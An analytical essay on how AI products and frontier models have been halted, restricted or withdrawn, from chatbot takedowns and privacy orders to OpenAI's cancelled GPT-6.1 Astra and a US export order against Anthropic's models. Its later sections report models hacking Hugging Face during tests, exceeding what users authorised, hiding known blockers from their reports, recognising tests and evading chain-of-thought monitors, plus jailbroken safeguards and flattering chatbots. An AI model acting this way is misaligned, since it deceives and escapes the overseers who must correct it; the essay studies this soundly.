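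South Korea's Lee Luda, or Iruda, was a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It attracted more than 750,000 users within weeks of its December 2020 launch, according to AFP's *S. Korean online chatbot suspended for hate speech* (2021). Its maker, Scatter Lab, took it down after 20 days because it had insulted sexual minorities and disabled people. Scatter Lab had also trained it on people's private messages without proper permission. Days later, the company decided to discard the database and the model, Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*.

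Scatter Lab then spent 21 months on a replacement. One reason to persist was that some users had seen Luda as their only friend, according to the interview *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (2021). The new version, released in October 2022, wrote its own replies instead of repeating sentences real people had written. The company had also disguised the personal details in its training data and introduced penalties for abusive users, drawing on an ethics checklist developed with the government. Lee reports in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* that 99.56 percent of sampled replies were safe, against a target of 99 percent. At that rate, someone who received 300 replies would see about one unsafe reply on average. Scatter Lab chose the target and did the checking itself, but its condition was more precise than the one Microsoft had set for Tay.

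In February 2024 Google kept its Gemini chatbot running but stopped it from making pictures of people, after users asked for German soldiers of 1943 and got some who were Black or Asian. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Demis Hassabis hoped to restore the feature within a few weeks, but it did not return until August, with a new image model and at first only for paying customers. Google did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of children.

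In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model caused ChatGPT to start flattering users and endorsing bad ideas. OpenAI began to reverse the update three days after releasing it. It could act quickly because it had an older version to return to, and ChatGPT never went offline. The company admitted that some testers had sensed a problem before the launch, and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future launches.

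OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, but so many users objected that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users who have grown attached to a chatbot can make it hard for a company to keep it withdrawn, even though switching it off may be easy.

### Privacy orders in Italy and South Korea

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked the companion chatbot Replika in February 2023 over risks to children. It then turned to ChatGPT, where a data breach had affected users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. On 31 March the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy.

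Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) lists what OpenAI had to do by 30 April to get the order lifted. It had to explain how it used personal data, ask users their age, and let people object to the use of their data for training and correct or erase false statements about themselves. A publicity campaign about training data was due by 15 May, and a working system for verifying ages by 30 September.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI said it had met the regulator's conditions, while The Next Web's *ChatGPT is back in Italy* (2023) said OpenAI had put "the majority" of the measures in place. The Garante's statement on lifting the block, quoted in ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), mentioned new information and rights for people outside Italy as well. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues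 that OpenAI would not have made such changes voluntarily. OpenAI's age check was weak at first, though, because it relied on users to tell the truth.

The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) records that the Garante announced a €15 million fine in December 2024, partly because OpenAI had allegedly not carried out the publicity campaign, one of the later measures. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that the Garante also found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. The 2023 conditions had required OpenAI to name a different legal basis but not to retrain the model.

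The Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that the court based its decision almost entirely on the procedural point that Ireland's regulator had by then become the lead authority for OpenAI. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI had broken the rules.

The Garante had less success with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. When the Garante asked for information in January 2025, the company replied that EU privacy law did not apply to it and that it had already removed its app from Italian stores. Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) notes that the website still worked in Italy. The Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy, partly because the company stored the data in China and had not given a clear legal basis for using it. The order has no end date and lists no conditions for lifting it. Longo reported in *Deepseek,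 here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that people could still use the website and any app they had already installed.

The Cross-Border Data Forum wrote in March 2026 that the order was still in force and had effectively excluded DeepSeek from the Italian market. But DeepSeek had been negotiating with Italy's competition authority, which also protects consumers. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026) reports that the authority closed its case in exchange for binding commitments. These included Italian terms of service and a permanent warning in Italian about inaccurate answers, according to PPC Land (2026). DeepSeek would need neither if it had really left Italy. PPC Land also mentions that the paid version of Nova AI, an app available to Italians, offers DeepSeek's models.

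DeepSeek stopped new downloads in South Korea on 15 February 2025 while it worked with the country's privacy regulator, AP (2025) reported. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent what users typed to a subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, without the users' consent, and recommended deleting that data. If DeepSeek accepted the recommendations, it would be legally required to report on its progress, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025).

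DeepSeek's app returned to South Korea on 28 April with a Korean privacy policy and a way for users to opt out of having their data used for training. The regulator had let DeepSeek decide when to resume downloads, and an official said the regulator had not yet verified the deletion, according to Asia Economy's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

Ireland's regulator went further and delayed some training. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train language models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, Meta went ahead nearly a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object and technical protections for personal data. Regulators have rarely secured a halt to development, and this one covered only one source of data. Meta released new models in the meantime.

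### Character.AI and Grok

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. After parents sued over harm to teenagers, including a 14-year-old who had killed himself, the company announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. It kept the service for adults and offered teenagers more limited features, such as interactive stories. The halt works only if the company can tell who is under 18, and nobody outside the company can force it to keep the halt in place.

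Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X were getting Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs so that people, including children, appeared undressed. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia did so the next day, and the Philippines soon followed. xAI then restricted the editing of pictures of real people. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after xAI promised safeguards. Indonesia said it would block Grok again if the violations continued.

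The EU has since turned this objection into a general rule. Euronews' *Ue, entra in vigore il divieto di app che generano deepfake* (2026) reports that a ban on apps that make sexualised deepfakes took effect on 2 December 2026, and that the European Commission was then asking Apple, Google and Meta how they kept such apps off their platforms. If app stores enforce the ban, it will be harder for developers to ignore than the Italian order was for DeepSeek.

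### The end of a product and the end of a line

Microsoft released another chatbot, Zo, nine months after it took Tay down. In February 2023 it added a much more capable one to its search engine, Bing. When that chatbot threatened some users and told others it loved them, Microsoft limited the length of conversations instead of withdrawing it. Meta began releasing its Llama language models in 2023 and put an assistant built on them into its apps.

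Tay is gone, but Microsoft replaced it with another chatbot. The halt therefore lasted if people objected to Tay itself, but not if they objected to releasing chatbots that strangers can provoke into abuse. Later chatbots have better filters, but these don't always work. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler on the same social network where Tay had failed. Unlike Tay, which had been a side project, Grok was its developer's main product. xAI deleted posts and briefly restricted Grok's replies, then released a more powerful version the next day.

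### Regulators' conditions and companies' promises

| Product | Halt began | Trigger | Who decided | Time offline | Condition for return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | March 2016 | Racist tweets | Microsoft | Over 10 years | Microsoft's confidence that it could foresee abuse | Lasted |
| Lee Luda | January 2021 | Insults and misuse of private messages | Scatter Lab | About 650 days | Company's own safety target | Restarted |
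| Galactica demo | November 2022 | Invented science | Meta | Over 4 years | None | Lasted, but the model stayed available |
| ChatGPT, Italy | March 2023 | Privacy | Data protection authority | 28 days | Published list of measures | Restarted, with some measures still due |
| Tessa | May 2023 | Diet advice | Eating disorders association | Over 3 years | Investigation and repair | Lasted |
| Gemini's pictures of people | February 2024 | Historical errors | Google | 188 days | Google's own testing | Restarted |
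| DeepSeek, Italy | January 2025 | Privacy | DeepSeek for the app, then the data protection authority | App removed from stores, website still accessible | None listed | Order still in force in March 2026, only partly obeyed |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | February 2025 | Privacy | DeepSeek, on the regulator's advice | 72 days, new downloads only | Regulator's recommendations | Restarted, with deletion unverified |
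| GPT-4o update | April 2025 | Flattery | OpenAI | None, as an older version took over | None | Lasted for that update |
| Character.AI's open-ended chat for under-18s | November 2025 | Lawsuits over harm to teenagers | Character.AI | Over a year | None | Lasted, as far as is known |
| Grok, Indonesia | January 2026 | Sexualised images | Government | 22 days | Promised safeguards | Restarted |
| Grok, Malaysia | January 2026 | Sexualised images | Government | 12 days | Promised safeguards | Restarted |

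Halts that companies chose themselves lasted much longer than those that involved a regulator or government. Four of the five halts in the second group ended within 11 weeks, while the fastest voluntary return took 188 days. This is only weak evidence against the authority view, because the two groups of products were very different. Regulators mostly acted against popular services that their owners badly wanted to bring back. Tay, Galactica and Tessa earned their owners little or nothing, which fits the sceptical view that halts last when stopping costs the owner little.

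A quick return is not a failure if the company has answered the objection. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI had published a privacy notice, but only Microsoft could tell whether it was confident enough to bring back Tay. Clear conditions probably sped up the returns because companies knew what changes would be enough.

The privacy regulators' conditions were also fairly easy to meet, because they mostly concerned notices, consent and users' rights. Neither regulator required proof that ChatGPT or DeepSeek had stopped inventing facts before it could return. Italy's competition authority got DeepSeek to promise investment in reducing such errors, but DeepSeek only had to report that it had taken the measures, not show that the errors had become rarer. A condition that required proof of how a model behaves would be much harder to write and check.

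Regulators had the most leverage while a chatbot was still withdrawn. OpenAI changed its notices and settings while ChatGPT was blocked, but the publicity campaign due after its return ended in a court case. South Korea let DeepSeek's app return before checking that the company had deleted the data. Digital Policy Alert lists that case as concluded on 27 November 2025, seven months after the app returned.

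## Frontier models held back by their own developers

Organisations gave up little income when they withdrew Tay and Tessa or stopped selling facial recognition to police. But a frontier model is its developer's main product, and rivals sell close substitutes. Before 2026, developers rarely held back a valuable model while their rivals advanced.

### GPT-2 and the six-month letter

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but did not release it. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), the company said it was worried about malicious uses, such as fake news and automated spam. It released a version about a twelfth of the size, then larger ones in May and August, while outside researchers looked for signs of misuse. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong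 evidence of misuse.

OpenAI gave up little by waiting, because it was not selling GPT-2. The delay protected the public less than it might have, since two recent graduates published their own copy of the full-sized model in August.

In July 2025 OpenAI indefinitely delayed another model that it planned to let anyone download. Altman explained that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*). OpenAI released the model less than four weeks later.

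The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, asked for much more in its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories, eventually more than 30,000, wanted every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way outsiders could verify. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

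No laboratory paused in response, and no government intervened. That May, Google said it was training Gemini, its next flagship model. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI four months later. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a response to the letter.

The letter shows that a public appeal was not enough to make competitors stop together. It is weaker evidence of what a developer would do after finding a fault in its own model, because the signatories objected to a whole class of future systems.

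### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

MacRumors (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during OpenAI's internal tests in July 2026. Anthropic and Meta found that their models had done similar things.

OpenAI slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra in August after voluntarily telling the US government, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic did not follow. Days earlier, it had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public, so they had to consider investors as well as customers.

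OpenAI used the delay to strengthen its safeguards. It reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests where people or programs tried to trick the model into helping with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one request in 12, though OpenAI had other safeguards around it.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it called the model its best aligned, meaning the most reliable at doing what people intended. In one of OpenAI's tests, which drew on the Hugging Face hack, testers gave a model a difficult or impossible task and checked whether it went beyond the authorised target. OpenAI reported that, without the safeguards used in public products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0 percent.

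OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October. Gangwar writes that it was supposed to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. But on 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release. The company said the model reported its own actions less honestly than GPT-6 Astra and was more likely to exceed what users had authorised, according to CBS News and Wall Street Journal reports that month. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model had failed to meet safety standards.

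These faults are worse in combination. A user can close an account that an agent opened without permission, but may never know it exists if the agent leaves it out of its report.

They also make an agent less useful, because a business that leaves an agent to work alone loses money if the agent hides its failures. OpenAI therefore had commercial as well as safety reasons to cancel. It was also trying to attract investors soon after a serious security incident. The case is still better evidence for the precedent view than most of the older halts, because OpenAI gave up a more capable model that it had planned to sell within weeks.

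Several academics welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He wanted companies to slow deployment while continuing the research needed to understand the risks. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" that companies were willing to stop a release, but said such decisions should not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

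Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was more doubtful, calling the decision one small step and saying that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change people see. He wanted governments to set enforceable rules. Governments set safety standards for the brakes in Baronchelli's comparison, but OpenAI itself wrote the standard for GPT-6.1 Astra, ran the tests and decided what to do about the result.

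### What GPT-6.2 Astra fixed

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, had expected a delay, and the cancellation affected customers in much the same way. GPT-6.1 Astra had been due in October, so they waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned for the next flagship.

They also had other new products to use in the meantime. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to its safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), about "dots", always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also released two other models in the 6.1 series, Sol and Terra (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*), so the halt applied to one model and not to the whole series. Terra's safety report, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026),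 is dated 26 October.

The new flagship had only partly overcome the two faults. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reproduces the main findings of the system card that OpenAI published with it:

- *Staying within limits.* GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of agents at work. This suggests that OpenAI avoided most of the decline it had seen in GPT-6.1 Astra, although this summary does not give a separate result for exceeding authorisation.
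- *Honest reporting.* GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", where a blocker is something that stops a task from going ahead. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a report by The New Stack that the model was twice as likely to hide coding failures in OpenAI's tests. Owen does not name the model it was compared with or give either model's rate. Doubling could mean a rise from 1 to 2 percent, which would be a nuisance, or from 20 to 40 percent, which would make the agent's reports close to useless.

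OpenAI cancelled one model partly because it reported less honestly than GPT-6 Astra, then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which also did worse than GPT-6 Astra on at least one measure of honest reporting. The decline may have been smaller the second time, but the main findings do not compare GPT-6.2 Astra with the cancelled model, so they do not show how much of the problem OpenAI had fixed.

The similar scores on other tests may also be less reassuring than they look. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would get good scores without being safe. Mowshowitz therefore thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. This worry is reasonable for the tests the model passed, but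 it does not account for the poor result on reporting, since a model that recognised that test would be expected to do better on it.

Barez had warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily fix the cause. OpenAI had similarly acknowledged, in a statement added to GPT-6 Astra's system card, that not observing failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

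In other ways, GPT-6.2 Astra carried more risk than the model it replaced. It was the first model OpenAI released after finding that it met the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

Keverenge reports that early users complained the model got stuck in loops and declared tasks finished too soon. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. In a second review, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the model "seems pretty misaligned to me". These are impressions, not controlled tests, but the complaint about unfinished work fits OpenAI's finding on reporting.

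OpenAI does not appear to have announced whether its staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra. Since August, it had required Astra models to pass alignment tests before internal use and then go through a period of restricted access. It had also paused any work that did not comply with the new safeguards. Those rules could have kept GPT-6.1 Astra from staff as well as customers, but cancelling the public release does not show that they did. Internal use matters because one of the models that hacked Hugging Face had not been released either.

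OpenAI has never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so in the narrowest sense the halt lasted. But GPT-6.2 Astra does the work intended for GPT-6.1 Astra and still has part of the same fault, so "replaced" is a better description. OpenAI might call it a restart, but nobody outside the company had the power to decide whether the model was ready.

### Claude Mythos, open to a few

A developer can also limit who uses a model instead of withholding it from everyone. Anthropic let only selected companies, including Apple, use Claude Mythos because the model can both find and exploit security flaws. Access was still limited in August 2026, according to MacRumors. Anthropic chose this restriction itself, whereas the US government ordered the withdrawal of its two most advanced models that June.

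A restricted release gives software companies time to repair their products before attackers get a similar tool. It also costs the developer less than withholding a model completely, because selected customers can still use it.

The head start lasts only until a rival offers something comparable more widely. In September OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, Semafor reports. OpenAI also gave businesses access first so that they could fix their weaknesses, but on launch day it described the model as the most capable it had ever broadly deployed. Axios notes that Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models that week. Once OpenAI also had a powerful hacking tool, Anthropic's restriction on Mythos could not stop such tools from spreading, though it may have reduced the number of people with access until then.

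### What the written promises say

Some developers had promised in advance to stop if their models became too dangerous. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as models improve. The company said the policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, a promise that did not depend on what rivals did.

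In 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promised to go further. They signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, agreeing not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company set for itself.

In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back its promise to pause, according to the August article on Astra's delay. Anthropic argued in the revised policy that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace. Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development, but only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

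In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains its "High" and "Critical" thresholds, to allow it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly.

Both revisions support the sceptical view, because each company gave competition as a reason to weaken its rules. One sensible argument for the revisions is that a careful developer that stops alone loses influence over how others build AI, and may not prevent the danger anyway. But every developer can make the same argument, including one that overestimates its own carefulness, and if they all wait for the others to act safely, none has to go first.

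The promises were also a poor guide to what the companies did. Anthropic restricted Mythos in the same year it weakened its promise to pause. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra more than a year after giving itself more freedom to respond to rivals. Both companies showed some restraint while competing, but only over particular models and for limited periods.

### What a delay costs

The evaluation group METR provides a way to estimate how far rivals would advance during a halt. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it uses a measure called the time horizon. A model with a ten-hour horizon would complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours.

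In November METR found that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, a rival's horizon after *m* months will be 2^(m/3.6) times as long as at the start. Fifty days is about 1.64 months, which gives 2^(1.64/3.6), or about 1.4. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, so a rival starting there would progress as follows:

| Length of halt | Growth in rival's time horizon | Rival's horizon at the end |
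|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.1 times | 29.5 hours |
| 50 days | 1.4 times | 37 hours |
| Six months | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| One year | 10 times | 272 hours |

These figures measure the halted developer's disadvantage only if it starts level with its rival and makes no progress while the rival follows the trend exactly. The time horizon is also an incomplete measure of competitive advantage, because customers care about price and reliability too, and a model that fails half the time is unsuitable for many jobs. The result is sensitive to the doubling time. METR's early 2025 estimate of about seven months would give a factor of only 1.2 after 50 days and 1.8 after six months.

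The assumption of no progress is clearly wrong for the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's researchers could keep working and apply what they learned from the failed model to the next one, and the company kept earning money from its older models. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI lost some sales and some of the money it spent on GPT-6.1 Astra, but it still made progress during those 50 days.

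Stopping development takes away these advantages. Researchers cannot train the next version. The company could recover some of the cost by using the idle chips to serve customers, but customers would have less reason to stay as rivals released better models. Some researchers might leave for companies that were still training.

OpenAI accepted losing some ground to rivals in August, when it paused some of its model work over safety concerns, Axios reported. How much ground a developer loses depends heavily on how long it stops. On METR's trend, a rival's time horizon would grow by only about 9 percent during a complete two-week stop. During a six-month halt, the length the 2023 signatories wanted, it would more than triple unless the rival stopped too.

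## Government orders, lawsuits and agreements to stop frontier AI

A developer that stops alone falls behind its rivals, so a long frontier pause would probably require several developers to stop together. A government or a court could try to force them to, or the developers could agree among themselves. By early December 2026 the US government had forced finished frontier models off the market once, for 19 days.

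### The order against Fable and Mythos

The United States has no law for licensing frontier models, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement in place by October 2026 a de facto licensing system. It began with President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which invited developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release but expressly ruled out a mandatory licence.

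Ten days later the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's two newest models, which share the same underlying system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) give this sequence of events:

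| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have got round the safeguards |
| 12 June | Officials fail to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable, then impose export controls; users lose access that evening |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
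| 1 July | Fable returns worldwide |

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. This one required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

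According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department's legal grounds were its power to impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second ground fits a worldwide restriction badly, since most foreign users have nothing to do with those services. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger.

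Letting someone use a model over the internet is also probably not an export. Commerce had advised companies since 2009 that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

The department's best reply may be that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on huge numbers of its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the rules already exempt compiled programs from this kind of control, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from them. A customer with staff in Canada sued over the order on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later,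 and no court is reported to have ruled on the question.

### What changed in 19 days

Fortune (2026) reported that officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once the company had addressed their security concerns. This condition was about as vague as the one California had set for reinstating Cruise's permit.

Anthropic met it mainly with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company said the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to assign technical staff to help test them. In his letter lifting the controls, which the Reuters journalists Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman saw, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose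 them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

The models restarted because Anthropic had fixed the fault that prompted the order. But the fix was narrow. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards). If officials had objected to releasing any model this capable that could be jailbroken, no classifier would have satisfied them.

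### How far safety was the reason

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, said it could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's claim that the technique exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known.

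In Amazon's report, Fable had written code showing how to exploit one flaw. Anthropic later tested older and weaker models on the same material, and all of them could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings. If they are right, attackers lost very little when Fable was taken away.

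Anthropic's bad relations with the administration are another reason to be suspicious of the June order. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that this history made it hard to tell a safety measure from an attempt to crush a company the government disliked. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it.

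The government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later suggests that hostility to Anthropic wasn't the whole explanation. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. An official had already said that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. GPT-5.6 Sol was plausibly close to that level, since OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes it as competitive with an earlier version of Mythos on a test of exploiting security flaws.

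But OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order after it had already launched. An Anthropic source said the company had 90 minutes' warning. Most likely, a real security worry started the halt, and mistrust on both sides made it harsher than the evidence justified.

### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June with about 20 companies. It said this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including network defenders. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the model, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July.

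A source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI permission, but a White House official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "No such permission is required or granted."

The limits on the release were mainly aimed at people who might misuse the model. They could not have prevented that month's attack on Hugging Face, because GPT-5.6 Sol helped carry it out from inside OpenAI, where staff could use the model throughout.

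### A licence without published rules

The Center for American Progress paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. Kessler came close to agreeing when a congressman asked what would make the next company come forward. He replied that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they don't.

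The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it. Conner worries that a president could use such a system to secretly favour one company or political party. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure and court review.

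Anthropic, whose chief executive also favours a legal power to block models, wanted the process to be transparent and based on technical facts.

The June order is encouraging for the authority view on one point, because a body outside the company stopped a very profitable product within hours, and the product stayed off the market until the company had changed it. Most regulators in the older cases achieved less. But the condition was secret, so outsiders can't check whether officials waited until Anthropic had answered their objection. The officials were independent of Anthropic but not of the president, who wanted American AI companies to stay ahead of China's.

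### The EU's power to recall a model

The EU's version has published rules, but the EU has yet to use its strongest powers. Only the European Commission can use them against general-purpose models, and it acts through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to take four steps, which 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists by article:

1. demand documents and information from the developer (Article 91);
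2. evaluate the model, and require access to it for that purpose (Article 92);
3. request changes, or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93);
4. fine a developer that does not comply (Article 101).

The Commission may ask for measures to reduce a risk if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect the EU as a whole. Article 93 does not require such a finding for a recall, only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". In practice, the Commission would need good evidence because a developer could challenge the request in the EU's courts. The Commission may also begin with a formal dialogue and make any promises the developer offers legally binding.

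By early December there were no reports that the Commission had restricted, withdrawn or recalled a model. Cornelißen reports that its spokesman reserved these steps for "extreme cases".

The Commission may also lack the staff to act quickly. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. A regulator that learns of a dangerous model this way is unlikely to stop it in time.

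### The lawsuits of November 2026

On 12 November four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, requested a much broader halt, asking the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Of all the orders and proposals of 2026, this request is the closest to the frontier pause campaigners have wanted since 2023, because it would cover several developers and both training and release.

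The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) says the complaint names five such practices, including the development of superintelligence and the "recursive self-improvement" of AI systems. The evidence includes the companies' own warnings that their technology could destroy humanity. No defendant had filed a response by 13 November, and no ruling has been reported since.

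The nonprofits face a hard task. Private plaintiffs can use this law only if they lost money or property because of the practice, although California's supreme court decided in 2023 that an organisation may count staff time it spent responding. The nonprofits must then persuade a state judge to halt the main work of five of the world's most valuable companies before any legislature has voted to halt it. The judges in the Idaho and Dutch benefits cases could point to people whom a system had already affected and a right it had violated, whereas much of the harm in this case lies in the future.

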